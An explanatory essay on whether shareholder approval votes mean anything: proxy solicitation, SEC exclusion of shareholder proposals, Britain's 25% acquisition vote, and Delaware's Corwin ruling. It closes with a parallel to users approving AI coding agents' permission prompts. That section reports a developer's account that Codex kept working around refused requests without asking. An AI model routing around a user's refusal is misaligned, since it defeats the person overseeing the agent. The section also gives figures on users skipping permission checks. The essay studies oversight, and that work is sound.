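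But 40% of the filings urged people to vote, and many targeted shareholders who hadn't voted yet or employees who owned shares. Extra votes from people who haven't studied the proposal add little information. Listokin suggests that some uninformed shareholders may vote with management just to stop the calls.

The jump was larger for proposals ISS opposed, which is the strongest reason to doubt that managers' influence mostly helps shareholders. Managers could be right and ISS wrong about some of these proposals. But managers changed fewer results at companies with many institutional shareholders, who are best able to understand the information managers supply. That is hard to explain if managers usually won because their information was good.

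### Keeping shareholders' proposals off the ballot

Boards also have some control over what shareholders can propose. Rule 14a-8 lets a company exclude a shareholder proposal on grounds such as that it concerns ordinary business, that the company has already done most of what is proposed, or that the shareholder missed a deadline. Companies used to ask the SEC's staff to confirm that the staff would not object to an exclusion. The staff considered the arguments, and a favourable answer gave the company some protection if the shareholder complained.

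In November 2025 the staff stopped judging most of these requests. A company must still give notice, but if it states that it has a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal, the staff reply that they don't object, generally without considering whether the company is right. The main exception is claims that a proposal is improper under state law.

Companies filed 170 notices to exclude shareholder proposals by 1 June 2026, compared with 360 requests in the same period a year earlier, according to *2026 Shareholder Proposal Season Early Review and Look Ahead to 2027* (Goldberg, Sasfai and colleagues, 2026). That is a drop of 53%, although many people had expected companies to exclude far more proposals. The number of shareholder proposals fell by only 15%.

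Marchis-Mouren and Lapore found that companies sought to exclude 27% of shareholder proposals in 2024, 42% in 2025 and 26% in 2026. The 2025 figure was unusually high, after the SEC made exclusion easier that February, so comparing 2026 only with 2025 exaggerates the change. The share of proposals that reached a vote was 64% in 2024, 60% in 2025 and 64% in 2026. On both measures, the results under the new policy were about the same as in 2024.

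Companies may have held back because they could no longer rely on the staff's judgement if a shareholder sued. They used the ordinary business argument, which is often open to dispute, in about a third of the notices, down from 56% of requests the year before. Some of the technical objections were very narrow. John Chevedden, who files more governance proposals than anyone else, had many excluded because companies objected to the word "enduring" in his standard text.

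By early June, shareholders had filed six lawsuits over exclusions. Companies settled three by carrying out the proposal or putting it on the ballot, and one shareholder dropped the case. One court ruled for the shareholder, and the company included the proposal. Another court refused to intervene, and the company left the proposal out. In July the SEC's chairman defended the policy, noting that fewer than 4% of the notices had led to lawsuits. But many shareholders can't afford to sue over an advisory proposal, so the small number of lawsuits doesn't show that the other exclusions were justified.

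The policy's effect on private bargaining is harder to determine. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore counted fewer shareholder withdrawals, 11% of proposals compared with 17% in 2025. Goldberg and colleagues think the true number probably rose, because shareholders often withdraw a proposal after a private agreement that neither side announces.

The SEC is considering changes to Rule 14a-8, and some observers expect it to try to abolish the rule. Goldberg and colleagues think abolition would take more than a year and face court challenges. In the meantime, some shareholders might propose company bylaws that guarantee their proposals a place on the ballot without the federal rule. Others are already turning to director elections, where they can oppose the board without getting a proposal onto the ballot.

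## Whether a high approval rate means the vote does nothing

Shareholders could approve about 97% of what boards propose because they never study the proposals, because they copy a proxy advisor, or because managers have arranged the ballot. They could also approve that many after judging every proposal carefully, if most of the proposals are good.

### The same approval rate from different voters

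Suppose boards make 1,000 proposals, of which 970 are good for shareholders and 30 are bad. The shareholders study them and approve 99% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. They therefore approve about 960 good proposals and six bad ones, an approval rate of 96.6%, even though they reject 24 of the 30 bad ones.

Another group reads nothing and approves proposals at random 96.6% of the time.

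| | Careful voters | Random voters |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals approved, out of 970 | 960 | 937 |
| Bad proposals refused, out of 30 | 24 | 1 |
| Approval rate | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 3.4% |

If each bad proposal would cost shareholders $10 million and each good one would earn them $2 million, the careful group saves $240 million by refusing 24 bad proposals and gives up $20 million by refusing ten good ones. The random group saves $10 million and gives up $66 million, so it would do better without a vote.

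The approval rate depends on three things:

approval rate = share of good proposals × chance of approving a good one + share of bad proposals × (1 − detection rate)

A vote count gives only the left-hand side of the equation, and many combinations of values on the right fit it. If shareholders approve 97% of proposals, the harmful ones they rejected can make up at most 3% of all proposals. That rate should therefore worry someone who thinks boards often propose harmful things much more than someone who thinks they rarely do. Approval can even rise when proposals get worse, as in the model where managers overturn most of the defeats they contest.

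Researchers who study AI agents can measure the detection rate by planting a dangerous command and counting how many people refuse it. Boards are unlikely to propose a bad merger just to test shareholders, so studies of companies use share prices instead.

*Shareholder voting in mergers and acquisitions* (Tokbolat, Thompson and Le, 2018) examined resolutions that British shareholders approved between 1997 and 2015. More shareholders dissented when the buyer's shares had reacted badly to the deal's announcement, which wouldn't happen if they voted at random. They also dissented more when they were generally unhappy with management, and the level of dissent helped predict how share prices would react to later deals.

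This is some evidence that shareholders used judgement, though they may not have studied the deals, since they could have followed the market's reaction. But every resolution in the sample passed, so the dissenters didn't stop any of these deals.

### Why deterrence hides the evidence

A vote that works very well may never produce a refusal. Suppose a chief executive would gain the equivalent of $5 million from a bad acquisition, perhaps through higher pay at a bigger company. A public refusal would damage her career by the equivalent of $10 million. If d is the chance that shareholders refuse a bad deal, she proposes one only if:

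5 × (1 − d) > 10 × d

That holds only when d is below one-third. More generally, the vote deters her when:

chance of refusal > private gain ÷ (private gain + cost of being refused)

Shareholders who would refuse four out of five bad deals are well above that level, so she proposes only good deals, and they approve nearly all of them. The voting results then don't show that shareholders can detect bad deals, because no bad deals come to a vote. The approval rate would be almost the same if shareholders approved everything without looking.

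Comparing decisions that need a vote with similar decisions that don't can help separate these cases, which studying the votes more closely won't do.

### British acquisitions just above and below 25%

In the United States, that comparison is difficult because the buyer can often choose whether to hold a vote. When Kraft bid for the British chocolate maker Cadbury in 2010, Kraft's largest shareholder, Warren Buffett, thought the price was too high. The original offer required a vote of Kraft's shareholders. After Buffett objected, Kraft cut the number of new shares it would issue to 18% of its existing shares, according to Mason and colleagues, and no longer needed the vote. If managers avoid votes on their worst deals, the deals that go to a vote will look better even if voting improves nothing.

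Becht, Polo and Rossi (2016), in *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?*, avoided this problem by studying Britain, where the target's relative size determined whether the buyer's shareholders voted, however the buyer paid. The listing rules compared the two companies on several measures, including gross assets, profits, the price as a share of the buyer's market value, and gross capital, which includes debt. If the target exceeded 25% of the buyer on any measure, the purchase was Class 1 and needed a binding vote. If the highest ratio was between 5% and 25%, the purchase was Class 2, and the buyer only had to announce it.

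Becht and colleagues took a random half of the acquisitions by companies on the London Stock Exchange's main market between 1992 and 2010. They left out financial companies, very small deals, and announcements that coincided with other news. Shareholders voted on 332 of the 1,109 completed acquisitions that remained, and approved all of them.

Although shareholders approved every deal put to this vote, the buyer's shares had an average abnormal return of 2.5% over the three days around the announcement when the deal needed a vote, compared with 0.8% when it didn't. Buyers that faced a vote gained $13.6 billion in total, while those that didn't lost $3 billion. Becht and colleagues also express the gain as 8 cents per dollar, presumably per dollar spent on acquisitions.

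The percentage returns are more reliable than the dollar totals. The average deal with a vote gained $41 million while the median gained only $1.6 million, so a few very large buyers account for much of the $13.6 billion total. Large buyers also explain how Class 2 deals could have a positive average percentage return and still lose money overall.

Deals that needed a vote were bigger relative to the buyer, and that could affect returns by itself. Becht and colleagues therefore looked at deals priced between 15% and 35% of the buyer's market value. The average return was 3.0% for the 175 deals with a vote and 0.8% for the 120 without. A deal priced below 25% could still require a vote if the target exceeded the threshold on another measure.

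### The test at the threshold

Their strictest test was a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden change at a cutoff, as Malenko and Shen did with ISS's rule on executive pay. For each deal, they took the highest of the four ratios and subtracted 25. Suppose a target has 12% of the buyer's gross assets, 18% of its profits and 22% of its gross capital, and the price is 27% of the buyer's market value. The highest ratio is 27%, so the deal scores +2 and should need a vote. If the price were 24% of the buyer's market value, the deal would score −1 and shouldn't need one.

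If returns jump at zero, the requirements that begin there are the likeliest cause.

The score didn't perfectly predict whether a deal would go to a vote, partly because the regulator could adjust the figures when a test gave an odd result. Becht and colleagues therefore divided the jump in returns at the cutoff (3.9 percentage points) by the jump in the chance of a vote (50 points), as Malenko and Shen had done with ISS's opposition. This gives an estimated effect of a vote on returns of about 7.8 percentage points. With wider or narrower ranges of deals around the cutoff, the estimate was between 5 and 6 points.

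The method fails if executives can choose which side of the cutoff their deals fall on. Li and colleagues found that US deals mixing cash and shares clustered just below 20%, but Becht and colleagues found no such cluster below 25% in Britain. Executives there can't make the target smaller by paying cash instead of shares, and they would find it hard to manipulate four measures at once.

The method is clever, but the estimate of 7.8 points is very uncertain. Only 174 deals were close enough to the cutoff and had enough data, and the margin of error runs from about zero to 16 points. Becht and colleagues also checked whether deals on either side of the cutoff differed in 12 other respects, such as the buyer's size and debt, and found no statistically significant differences. But these checks were so imprecise that even an estimated difference of 74 percentage points in the share of all-cash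 deals was not significant, and they could easily have missed differences that matter.

The vote may not be the only cause of the jump in returns. For a deal above 25%, the buyer also had to send shareholders a circular, a detailed document explaining the purchase, which the regulator had to approve first. Investors may have welcomed the extra information, or executives may have prepared more carefully because the regulator would check their work. The vote let shareholders stop a deal, so it is a plausible cause of the higher returns, but its effect can't be separated in this study from that of the rest of the procedure.

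In an earlier version of the study, Becht and colleagues also compared the British deals with matched American ones, in which the buyers' shareholders lost $214 billion. American companies differed from British ones in many ways besides voting rules, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one at the threshold.

### How the vote may have worked

If executives had abandoned deals when they knew shareholders would vote, there should have been fewer deals just above 25% than just below. Becht and colleagues found no such drop. They conclude that executives made much the same acquisitions but paid less for them. A buyer's chief executive can tell the seller that her shareholders won't accept a higher price, and the seller has reason to believe her.

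There is little direct evidence on prices. Among listed targets near the threshold, the average premium was 33% in deals with a vote and 53% in deals without, but the second figure comes from only eight deals. Among all listed targets, the averages were only about three percentage points apart, and the median premium was slightly higher in deals with a vote.

The prospect of a vote may also have stopped executives from raising their bids to beat rivals. Buyers that needed a vote lost 16 of their 383 announced deals to rivals, while buyers that didn't need one lost only two of 881. Of the 16 rivals that beat buyers needing a vote, 14 didn't need one themselves. But 27% of the deals with a vote had listed targets, compared with 6% of those without, and a public bid for a listed company is more likely to attract a rival.

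If the buyer pays less, the target's shareholders receive less, so Becht and colleagues accept that they can conclude little from their results about whether voting makes society better off. An investor who owns shares in both companies might not gain either. Becht and colleagues had ownership data for only 22 deals with a vote and a listed target, but in those deals such investors held too few of the buyer's shares to affect the result.

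Executives sometimes misjudge their shareholders when they announce a deal. On 1 March 2010 Prudential, a British insurer, announced that it would buy the Asian life-insurance business of the American insurer AIG for $35.5 billion. Prudential's shares fell 22% relative to the market over two days. ISS recommended voting against the purchase on 26 May, and the next day a fund manager, Robin Geffen, said he had assembled holders of more than 10% of Prudential's shares to oppose it. Prudential asked for a lower price, AIG refused, and on 2 June Prudential abandoned the deal.

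Shareholders never voted on the deal, so it doesn't appear in any count of defeats. The failed attempt cost Prudential £377 million, but its share price recovered almost to its earlier level. ISS assessed more than 400 British acquisitions between 2002 and 2010 and opposed only two, including this one. The other was a car dealer's bid for a rival, which a different bidder bought.

### Filtering deals before shareholders see them

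Gatti makes a similar argument about the shareholders of companies being sold. He found that they rejected about 1% of mergers, but he doesn't conclude that they were rubber-stamping the rest. He thinks boards rarely propose undesirable deals because they expect shareholders to refuse them, which he calls the deal-filtering effect. He also thinks there is a premium effect, in which buyers pay more than they would if shareholders couldn't refuse.

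His voting figures are consistent with this, but equally consistent with shareholders who would approve anything. Nearly all the sellers in his data needed some form of shareholder approval, so he had no comparison like the one at the British threshold.

Gatti's main complaint about the vote is the delay. A company waiting to be sold may lose direction, and the longer it waits, the more can go wrong with the deal. How much the vote adds to the wait depends on what else has to happen before the deal closes. Warner Bros. Discovery's shareholders voted eight weeks after the board agreed to the sale, but the merger took more than five months after that to close, so the vote probably didn't delay it. In Britain, two-thirds of the votes that Becht and colleagues studied took place within a month of the announcement.

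If shareholder votes work mainly through the threat of refusal, perhaps companies could keep the threat and hold fewer votes. Gatti proposes letting companies replace the present system with a vote on demand or randomised approval. He also suggests a more modest change, speeding up the existing process by revising state laws and the SEC's review of merger documents.

Randomised approval can be tested against the chief executive in the earlier example, who stands to gain $5 million from a bad deal and lose $10 million from a refusal. She needs to face at least a one-in-three chance of refusal. If shareholders would refuse 80% of bad deals, the company would have to hold votes on more than 42% of deals to deter her:

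share of deals put to a vote × 80% > 33.3%

If a refusal would cost her $95 million, she would need to face only a 5% chance of it, so a vote on about one deal in 16 would be enough. Randomised approval therefore suits companies where a public defeat is disastrous for the people responsible. The draw would also have to happen after the board had committed to a deal. Otherwise a board with a bad deal could wait until it knew there would be no vote.

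Voting only on demand would avoid votes on deals that nobody opposes, but someone has to demand the vote. An activist with a large stake might do so, such as Two Seas, which campaigned against Core Scientific's sale. Where ownership is scattered, each shareholder might leave the demand to others, so that nobody makes it. Becht and colleagues think the British vote was a credible threat partly because the size tests triggered it automatically.

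Letting companies opt in is also a problem, because a board that wants to make bad deals would presumably choose whichever system restrained it least. Becht and colleagues suggest making votes on large acquisitions the default and letting shareholders opt out without the board's permission.

### When the buyer can avoid the vote

Mason and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about buyers' votes in the United States. In 1989 Nasdaq began requiring a vote when a company issued new shares equal to at least 25% of its existing ones for an acquisition, and it lowered the threshold to 20% in 1990. The New York and American stock exchanges already had similar rules, so Mason and colleagues could compare changes in acquisitions at Nasdaq companies with those at companies whose rules stayed the same. The comparison removes the effect of anything that changed for all companies at the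 time, such as a general rise in share prices.

After the change, Nasdaq companies made 45% fewer acquisitions of the kind that would trigger a vote. Their returns did not improve significantly, either when they announced deals or over the longer run. The results did not depend on institutional ownership either, although Nasdaq had suggested that the vote would help most at companies where it was low.

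Mason and colleagues conclude that, on average, the vote does buyers' shareholders more harm than good. They would keep shareholder voting for director elections and fundamental changes to the company. Managers went to some trouble to avoid the vote, so they clearly saw a drawback in it. But that drawback may have been a delay that hurt the company, or the risk that shareholders would reject something managers wanted for themselves.

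Their opening example, Time's purchase of Warner Communications, could be either. After Time switched to a cash offer and avoided the shareholder vote, its shares fell from a peak of $180 in June 1989 to about $119 when the merger closed in January 1990. Paramount had offered $200 a share for Time, so Time's shareholders might well have chosen differently from its managers.

The Nasdaq result contradicts the British one less than it first seems to. Managers could avoid the Nasdaq rule by paying cash, so there is little reason to expect it to improve acquisitions much. In Britain, where paying cash did not avoid a vote, returns were higher when shareholders voted. Li and colleagues also found higher returns above the American threshold in all-share deals, where buyers had less control over which side of the threshold they fell on.

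The most likely explanation is that a vote restrains buyers who can't get around it. This explanation rests on a British estimate with a wide margin of error and a Nasdaq rule change from more than 30 years ago, so it is only a reasonable reading of the evidence.

### Britain abolishes the vote

On 29 July 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial markets regulator, removed the vote that Becht and colleagues studied. A company must now publish information about any acquisition or disposal that exceeds 25% of its own size, but it doesn't need shareholder approval. The FCA's *Primary Markets Effectiveness Review* (2024) kept votes on cancelling a company's listing and on reverse takeovers, in which the target is larger than the buyer or the deal transforms the buyer's business, board or control.

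The FCA proposed the change in December 2023 because it wanted more companies to list their shares in London. It argued that the vote made British companies pay more in competitive auctions, and that sellers sometimes wouldn't consider them as bidders at all. A seller may well want compensation for the risk that the buyer's shareholders will reject the deal. Suppose one bidder offers £100 million and is certain to complete the purchase, while another bidder's shareholders have a 5% chance of rejecting it. If a failed sale would leave the seller with a business worth £80 million, the second bidder has to offer about £101 million to match the first.

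This seems to conflict with the finding that buyers facing a vote paid lower premiums. Both could be true, because a vote can make the seller ask for more and also make the buyer's executives less willing to pay it. The real disagreement is over the deals British companies lost. The FCA counts a lost auction as damage to competitiveness, while Becht and colleagues treat the 14 defeats by unconstrained rivals as a sign that the vote was preventing overpayment. Which is right depends on whether the winners paid too much, and neither established that.

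The FCA also pointed out that the stricter rules had not visibly raised the value of British companies' shares, and that investors willingly bought shares in countries without them. This is relevant to the claim that the vote attracts investors to London, but it is weaker evidence that the vote does nothing. A company that makes one large acquisition in ten years and gains 2% from the discipline of a vote would be worth slightly more, but nobody could distinguish that gain from the other reasons British and American share prices differ.

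The FCA was not persuaded that boards would routinely make large acquisitions without consulting investors, or that more of the deals would lose money. It noted that shareholders with at least 5% of a British company can demand a general meeting, and that shareholders can remove directors or sell their shares. It had also heard what it called anecdotal evidence of companies giving up deals after talking to shareholders. A vote that deters companies from proposing unpopular deals would produce such cases, although investors might have had the same influence without a vote.

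Thirteen responses to the final consultation came from companies, lawyers, banks and their associations, who strongly supported abolition. Another thirteen came from institutional investors and their advisers, who strongly opposed it. Sustainable Investor's *The FCA's Big Listings Gamble* reported that Jen Sisson, chief executive of the International Corporate Governance Network, an association of investors, was concerned about losing the vote.

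The investors argued that the prospect of a vote disciplined directors, and that a veto was better than suing or replacing directors after the money was gone. Small shareholders had a particular reason to object, because a board might consult its largest investors before a deal but was unlikely to consult small ones. Index funds couldn't easily sell if they disliked an acquisition. Some investors would have accepted a higher threshold as a compromise, and some accountants suggested one.

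The FCA accepted that its decision removed an attractive safeguard and was likely to affect investors' risk. But it thought the case for the vote assumed that boards and shareholders were on different sides, and that shareholders knew better than boards what was good for the company. The deterrence argument needs only the interests of boards and shareholders to diverge sometimes, which is the usual reason for reserving decisions to shareholders. A board can know far more than its shareholders and still be tempted to overpay, and a fairly small chance of refusal may be enough to restrain it.

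The FCA published its first observations on the new system in *Primary Market Bulletin 64* in July 2026, after examining the notices that companies publish about large transactions. It criticised some companies for describing risks in generic terms. Some boards had also changed the wording of a compulsory statement that the deal is in shareholders' best interests, and the FCA told companies to use the exact text. A law firm's summary on Mondaq called the exercise a "light monitoring review".

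These findings concern how companies describe their deals. The FCA didn't report whether companies had made worse acquisitions, paid higher prices or earned lower returns since 2024, so the review doesn't show whether abolishing the vote did harm. Vague descriptions of risk matter more now, because shareholders who can't refuse a deal can rely only on the notice when they decide whether to sell or to challenge the board.

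The FCA has promised a full review in 2029, five years after the change. By then researchers could repeat the test at the 25% threshold. If the vote raised returns above the threshold, the jump should have disappeared after July 2024. But the FCA abolished the compulsory circular at the same time as the vote, so researchers could not tell which of them had mattered, even if the change was clear. There may also be too few deals. Over 19 years, Becht and colleagues' half-sample contained 383 announced deals that needed a vote, which implies about 40 a year for the whole market. At that rate, five years would produce about 200, and only some would be close to the threshold.

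## What shareholder approval protects directors from in court

Shareholders who dislike how their board sold the company can sue the directors as well as vote against the sale. In Delaware, a vote in favour can end most of these lawsuits. A vote cast without thought can therefore be worse than no vote, because it can block a lawsuit that might have held the directors to account. Similarly, a careless approval could leave nobody answerable for an AI agent's mistake.

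Suppose 100 boards sell their companies, and ten of them each accept $50 million too little because they favour one buyer. Shareholders approve all 100 sales without asking how the boards behaved. If courts would have caught six of the ten and awarded the missing money, letting the votes end the lawsuits would cost shareholders $300 million.

But lawsuits cost money, and people sue over good deals too. Shareholders are better off keeping the lawsuits if they cost $2 million per sale, or $200 million in total, but better off without them at $4 million per sale, even though ten boards would go unpunished.

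### The case against KKR Financial's directors

In December 2013 the investment firm KKR agreed to buy KKR Financial Holdings, a listed company whose main business was financing KKR's takeovers. A KKR affiliate already managed the company's daily business under a contract with a $26.25 million termination fee. KKR offered 0.51 of its own units for each share, which was worth 35% more than the earlier market price. Wachtell Lipton (2015), the law firm that argued for the winning side, valued the deal at $2.6 billion.

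The merger needed approval from the holders of a majority of the shares that KKR and its affiliates didn't own, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Corwin v. KKR Financial Holdings LLC* (2015). Shareholders approved it on 30 April 2014.

Several shareholders sued the directors for damages, mainly claiming that KKR had controlled the company it was buying. When a buyer has such control, Delaware courts ordinarily require the defendants to show that both the price and the process were fair. The courts rejected this claim because KKR owned less than 1% of the shares, couldn't appoint directors and couldn't veto the board's decisions. The management contract may have put off other buyers, but investors had known about it when they bought their shares.

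The shareholders also argued that the directors had breached their Revlon duty, named after a 1986 case, to seek the best price when selling control of a company. In *Corwin v. KKR Financial Holdings LLC*, Strine (2015) wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court that it didn't matter whether this duty applied. The shareholders' vote meant that the court would use the business judgment rule, under which judges defer to a board's decision. The main remaining ground for challenge was waste, a deal so one-sided that it practically gives the company's property away.

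The court therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether the directors could have got a better price.

This protection applies only if the other side of the deal isn't a controlling shareholder and the deal is approved by a majority of disinterested shareholders, meaning those with no separate stake in it. These shareholders must also know all the important facts and be free to refuse.

### Why the court relied on the vote

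Judges are poorly placed to decide whether a business decision was wise. Shareholders have their own money at stake, and Strine reasoned that they can easily protect themselves by voting no. If they approved a deal freely and with full information, a lawsuit over it adds legal costs and may make directors too cautious, with little benefit.

The ruling also took less away from shareholders than it might seem. They can still ask a court to stop a merger before it closes, which is the main purpose of the Revlon duty. Many companies' charters already protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, so some of these lawsuits would have failed anyway. Strine also cited a long line of Delaware cases that had given shareholder votes the same effect.

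The argument is convincing if shareholders read the facts before voting, as the court assumes. A shareholder who has read them and likes the price has little reason to want a judge's opinion of it. But the court asks whether the company disclosed the facts, not whether shareholders read them, so the votes of those who read nothing protect the directors just as much.

### When the vote doesn't protect directors

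Directors lost this protection because of coercion in a 2017 case about Charter Communications, an American cable company. Charter wanted to buy two rivals, Time Warner Cable and Bright House Networks, but made the purchases conditional on shareholders also approving a share issue and a voting arrangement that favoured its largest shareholder, Liberty Broadband. The shareholders approved everything, and one of them sued.

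The court refused to dismiss the case because shareholders had to accept the arrangements with Liberty or lose two valuable purchases. Their votes showed only that they thought the whole package was worth having. The judge said that letting such votes protect directors would be "not a cleanse, but a white-wash" and would allow any board to attach a self-serving deal to an attractive one.

Poor disclosure can also defeat the protection. In *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009), the board of First Niles had been looking for a buyer, but the company's managers obstructed two bidders and proposed taking the company private instead. Only 50.28% of disinterested shareholders supported the necessary change to the charter. The Delaware Supreme Court found that the proxy statement had been materially misleading, so the directors couldn't rely on the vote.

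However, shareholders may struggle to prove that a company hid something. When private investment firms bought Del Monte Foods, the proxy statement described a fairly clean sale. Shareholders sued, and discovery, when each side must hand over documents, revealed that Del Monte's own bankers at Barclays had secretly manipulated the sale to earn fees for lending to the buyers. The case ended with an $89.4 million payment.

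James Cox, Tomas Mondino and Randall Thomas use the Del Monte case in *Understanding the (Ir)relevance of Shareholder Votes on M&A Deals* to show how the later KKR ruling could keep facts hidden. After KKR, a court can dismiss a lawsuit before discovery if the public documents look complete, but the facts missing from them may come out only in discovery. Shareholders can ask to inspect company records first, though they need a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing.

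### Approving the price without judging the directors

Cox and colleagues argue that shareholders are competent to judge a price but not to judge misconduct. Suppose a company's shares trade at $24 and its board agrees to sell at $30. A careful search for other buyers would have produced $34, but the directors didn't search because they preferred the first buyer. A well-informed shareholder should still vote for the sale if the alternative is $24. The vote shows that shareholders prefer $30 to $24, but the lawsuit would be about the extra $4 per share that a careful search would have produced.

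Shareholders who vote by proxy can't judge the directors' conduct, because they have no evidence, legal knowledge or way of questioning the people involved. The Delaware Supreme Court said in 1958 that a shareholders' meeting was not an appropriate place to decide whether a lawsuit had merit. According to Cox and colleagues, proxy advisors don't help shareholders judge that conduct, because they compare the merger with no merger and don't discuss what the directors did before announcing it.

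KKR Financial's proxy statement was 235 pages long. It described the negotiations, mentioned 15 lawsuits in general terms and attached the surviving complaints at the back. The body didn't say that a vote for the merger would also approve the directors' conduct. It reported that the board's independent committee thought the terms of the management contract, including the termination fee, made another buyer highly unlikely. It left out that the fee was about 1% of the deal's value, which is low for a termination fee.

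The same document contains some evidence in the directors' favour. The committee had negotiated KKR's offer up from 0.46 units per share to 0.51, an increase worth $1.17 per share at the price when the company filed the statement. Perhaps the directors would have won in court, but to judge that, a shareholder would have had to piece together facts from across the document, with no summary of the law or of each side's case.

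Cox and colleagues also object that a single yes vote both approves the deal and forgives the directors. They think this is coercive for the same reason as Charter's conditions, because shareholders can't take the premium and keep their right to sue. The American Law Institute, which drafts influential recommendations on the law, would similarly let shareholders end a lawsuit brought on the company's behalf only through a separate resolution that explained the facts and the legal issues.

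A separate vote on forgiveness would solve the bundling problem, but directors might rarely win it, because shareholders could accept the sale price and still vote to keep a possible claim for more. Defenders of the KKR ruling could say that this would bring back the expensive lawsuits the court wanted to avoid. The concern about cost is fair, but if shareholders would refuse forgiveness often enough to bring those lawsuits back, many who vote for a merger probably don't mean to forgive anyone.

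Some voters also have reasons to approve a bad deal. Mutual fund managers want companies to offer their funds in employees' retirement plans, so they may hesitate to oppose management. Trustees chosen by management run corporate pension funds. Many investors own shares in both the buyer and the target, so their gains on one side may offset their losses on the other. If a fund owns 5% of each company, a price that is $200 million too low costs it $10 million as a seller and saves it $10 million as a buyer.

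Cox and colleagues cite research by Chris Brooks, Zhong Chen and Yeqin Zeng that supports this concern. Common ownership made mergers more likely and reduced their premiums. Investors with shares in both companies were more likely to vote for mergers the market had received badly, while mutual funds without such holdings were more likely to vote against them.

### Shareholders who bought in order to vote yes

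Many of the people who vote on a merger weren't shareholders when the directors negotiated it. Merger arbitrageurs buy only after the announcement and need the deal to close, so they have little interest in whether the directors could have got a better price.

Cox and colleagues measured this change of ownership in 852 mergers from 2000 to 2015. They used the quarterly reports in which large institutions disclose their shareholdings, and counted an institution as short-term if its trading in a year exceeded the value of its portfolio. They compared its holdings in the target before and after the announcement.

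On average, short-term investors' share of institutional holdings rose by 11.2 percentage points in the first quarter. In the 20 deals with the largest shifts, it rose by between about 40 and just over 50 points. Institutions owned 66% of the average target, so the average shift was about 7% of all its shares, and the largest shifts would be roughly 26% to 33%.

The study then estimated how the shift was related to a deal's chance of completion, leaving out deals that regulators had stopped. Each extra percentage point went with a 0.30-point higher chance:

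estimated chance of completion = 91% + 0.30 × (shift − 11.2)

| Shift to short-term investors | Estimated chance of completion |
|---|---|
| None | 87.6% |
| 11.2 points (the average) | 91% |
| 21.2 points | 94% |

Compared with no shift, a large one therefore cuts the risk of failure by about six points, or half. Shareholders approved all 20 of the deals with the largest shifts.

This doesn't prove that arbitrageurs' votes got the deals through, because arbitrageurs try to pick deals that will succeed and would own more of the successful ones even if they never voted. Cox and colleagues tried to allow for this by controlling for deal features and the gap between the market price and the offer, which shows how risky investors think a deal is. But arbitrageurs may know things that these measures miss.

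The study also measured whether deals closed rather than how shareholders voted. A deal can fail because a better bidder appears, and deals with competing bids were 19 percentage points less likely to close. Few merger votes are close, so moving 7% of the shares to friendly voters would seldom change the result, though it could matter a great deal in a contested vote.

The sellers' choice also has a reasonable defence. Suppose a share traded at $20 before a $30 offer. In completed deals, the offer was on average 6.1% above the market price on the day after the announcement, so a typical seller would get about $28. Someone who sells at that price has taken most of the premium and seems fairly content with the deal. A shareholder who thought the company was worth $40 a share could have kept the share and voted no.

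But selling is weak evidence of how an investor judged the directors. Proxy solicitors told Cox and colleagues that many long-term investors sell even when they are unhappy with management, because they would rather take the premium than fight the deal. Many also sell before they can read about the negotiations. KKR Financial announced its merger on 16 December 2013 but didn't file the proxy statement describing the negotiations until 24 March 2014, so investors had three months to sell without reading it. The arbitrageurs who replaced them could read the details, but by then they needed the merger to close.

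Cox and colleagues conclude that courts should treat a yes vote as approval of the deal only, and judge the directors' conduct separately. Shareholders could still stop a merger, but a careless vote for one wouldn't prevent a court from examining how the board arranged it.

### Delaware's 2025 amendments

Delaware instead gave shareholder votes more effect. The KKR ruling didn't cover deals with controlling shareholders. In a 2024 case about the dating company Match Group, the Delaware Supreme Court held that courts would defer to such a deal only if an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders had both approved it.

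In March 2025 Delaware amended its corporation law so that either approval is enough to protect most deals with a controlling shareholder. Only deals that take a company private still need both. In other deals, an informed, uncoerced shareholder vote can protect the deal even if no independent committee negotiated it. Shareholders challenged the amendments as unconstitutional, and in June 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court agreed to consider the question in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*.

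Approval requires a majority of the votes that disinterested shareholders cast, not of all the shares they own. If they own 1,000 shares and vote 300 to 200 in favour, the deal gains the protection with the support of 30% of their shares. The amendments also narrowed the range of company records that shareholders can demand to see, which makes it harder to discover omissions from a proxy statement.

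## How people respond to approval requests from AI agents

Listed companies usually ask shareholders to vote once or twice a year, but a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and changes software, can ask its user for permission hundreds of times in one session. Most of these requests are permission prompts, each for a single action, such as running a command or editing a file. Unlike a shareholder, the user decides each one alone.

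### What the user sees

In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to replace one word in a file outside the project folder. Codex displayed a command and asked for permission to run it. The command was a short program that checked that the file existed, printed an error message if it didn't, replaced the word, and searched the file for the old and new words. A user who couldn't read such code would not have known from the prompt that only one word was going to change.

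Users can typically approve an action once, approve it and similar actions from then on, or refuse. Codex's prompt for a small edit included the option "Yes, and don't ask again" for the tool that made the edit, so a user who approved it could also have waived review of much larger edits. Some systems also let users correct an action before approving it, or attach comments (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*).

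A refusal may not stop an agent, because agents often look for another way to finish the task. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) spoke to a developer who had refused several requests from Codex. After a while Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the developer thought it had found a way around the refusals.

Agents also differ in what they ask about. Of the six that Zhong and colleagues compared, three, including Anthropic's Claude Code, ask before using their built-in tools to change project files, while the other three, including Codex, make such changes without asking. An agent that asks about harmless actions more often will tend to have a higher approval rate, even if its users are just as careful.

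### How often users approve

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). That is about the same as the approval rate for management proposals at American companies between 2003 and 2015. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93%.

The 97% covers only the prompts that users still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Anthropic says 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. About 62% had clicked "don't ask again" for commands or used a mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

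The 97% excludes actions taken when people skip the checks. All of those actions go ahead, so the overall share is probably higher.

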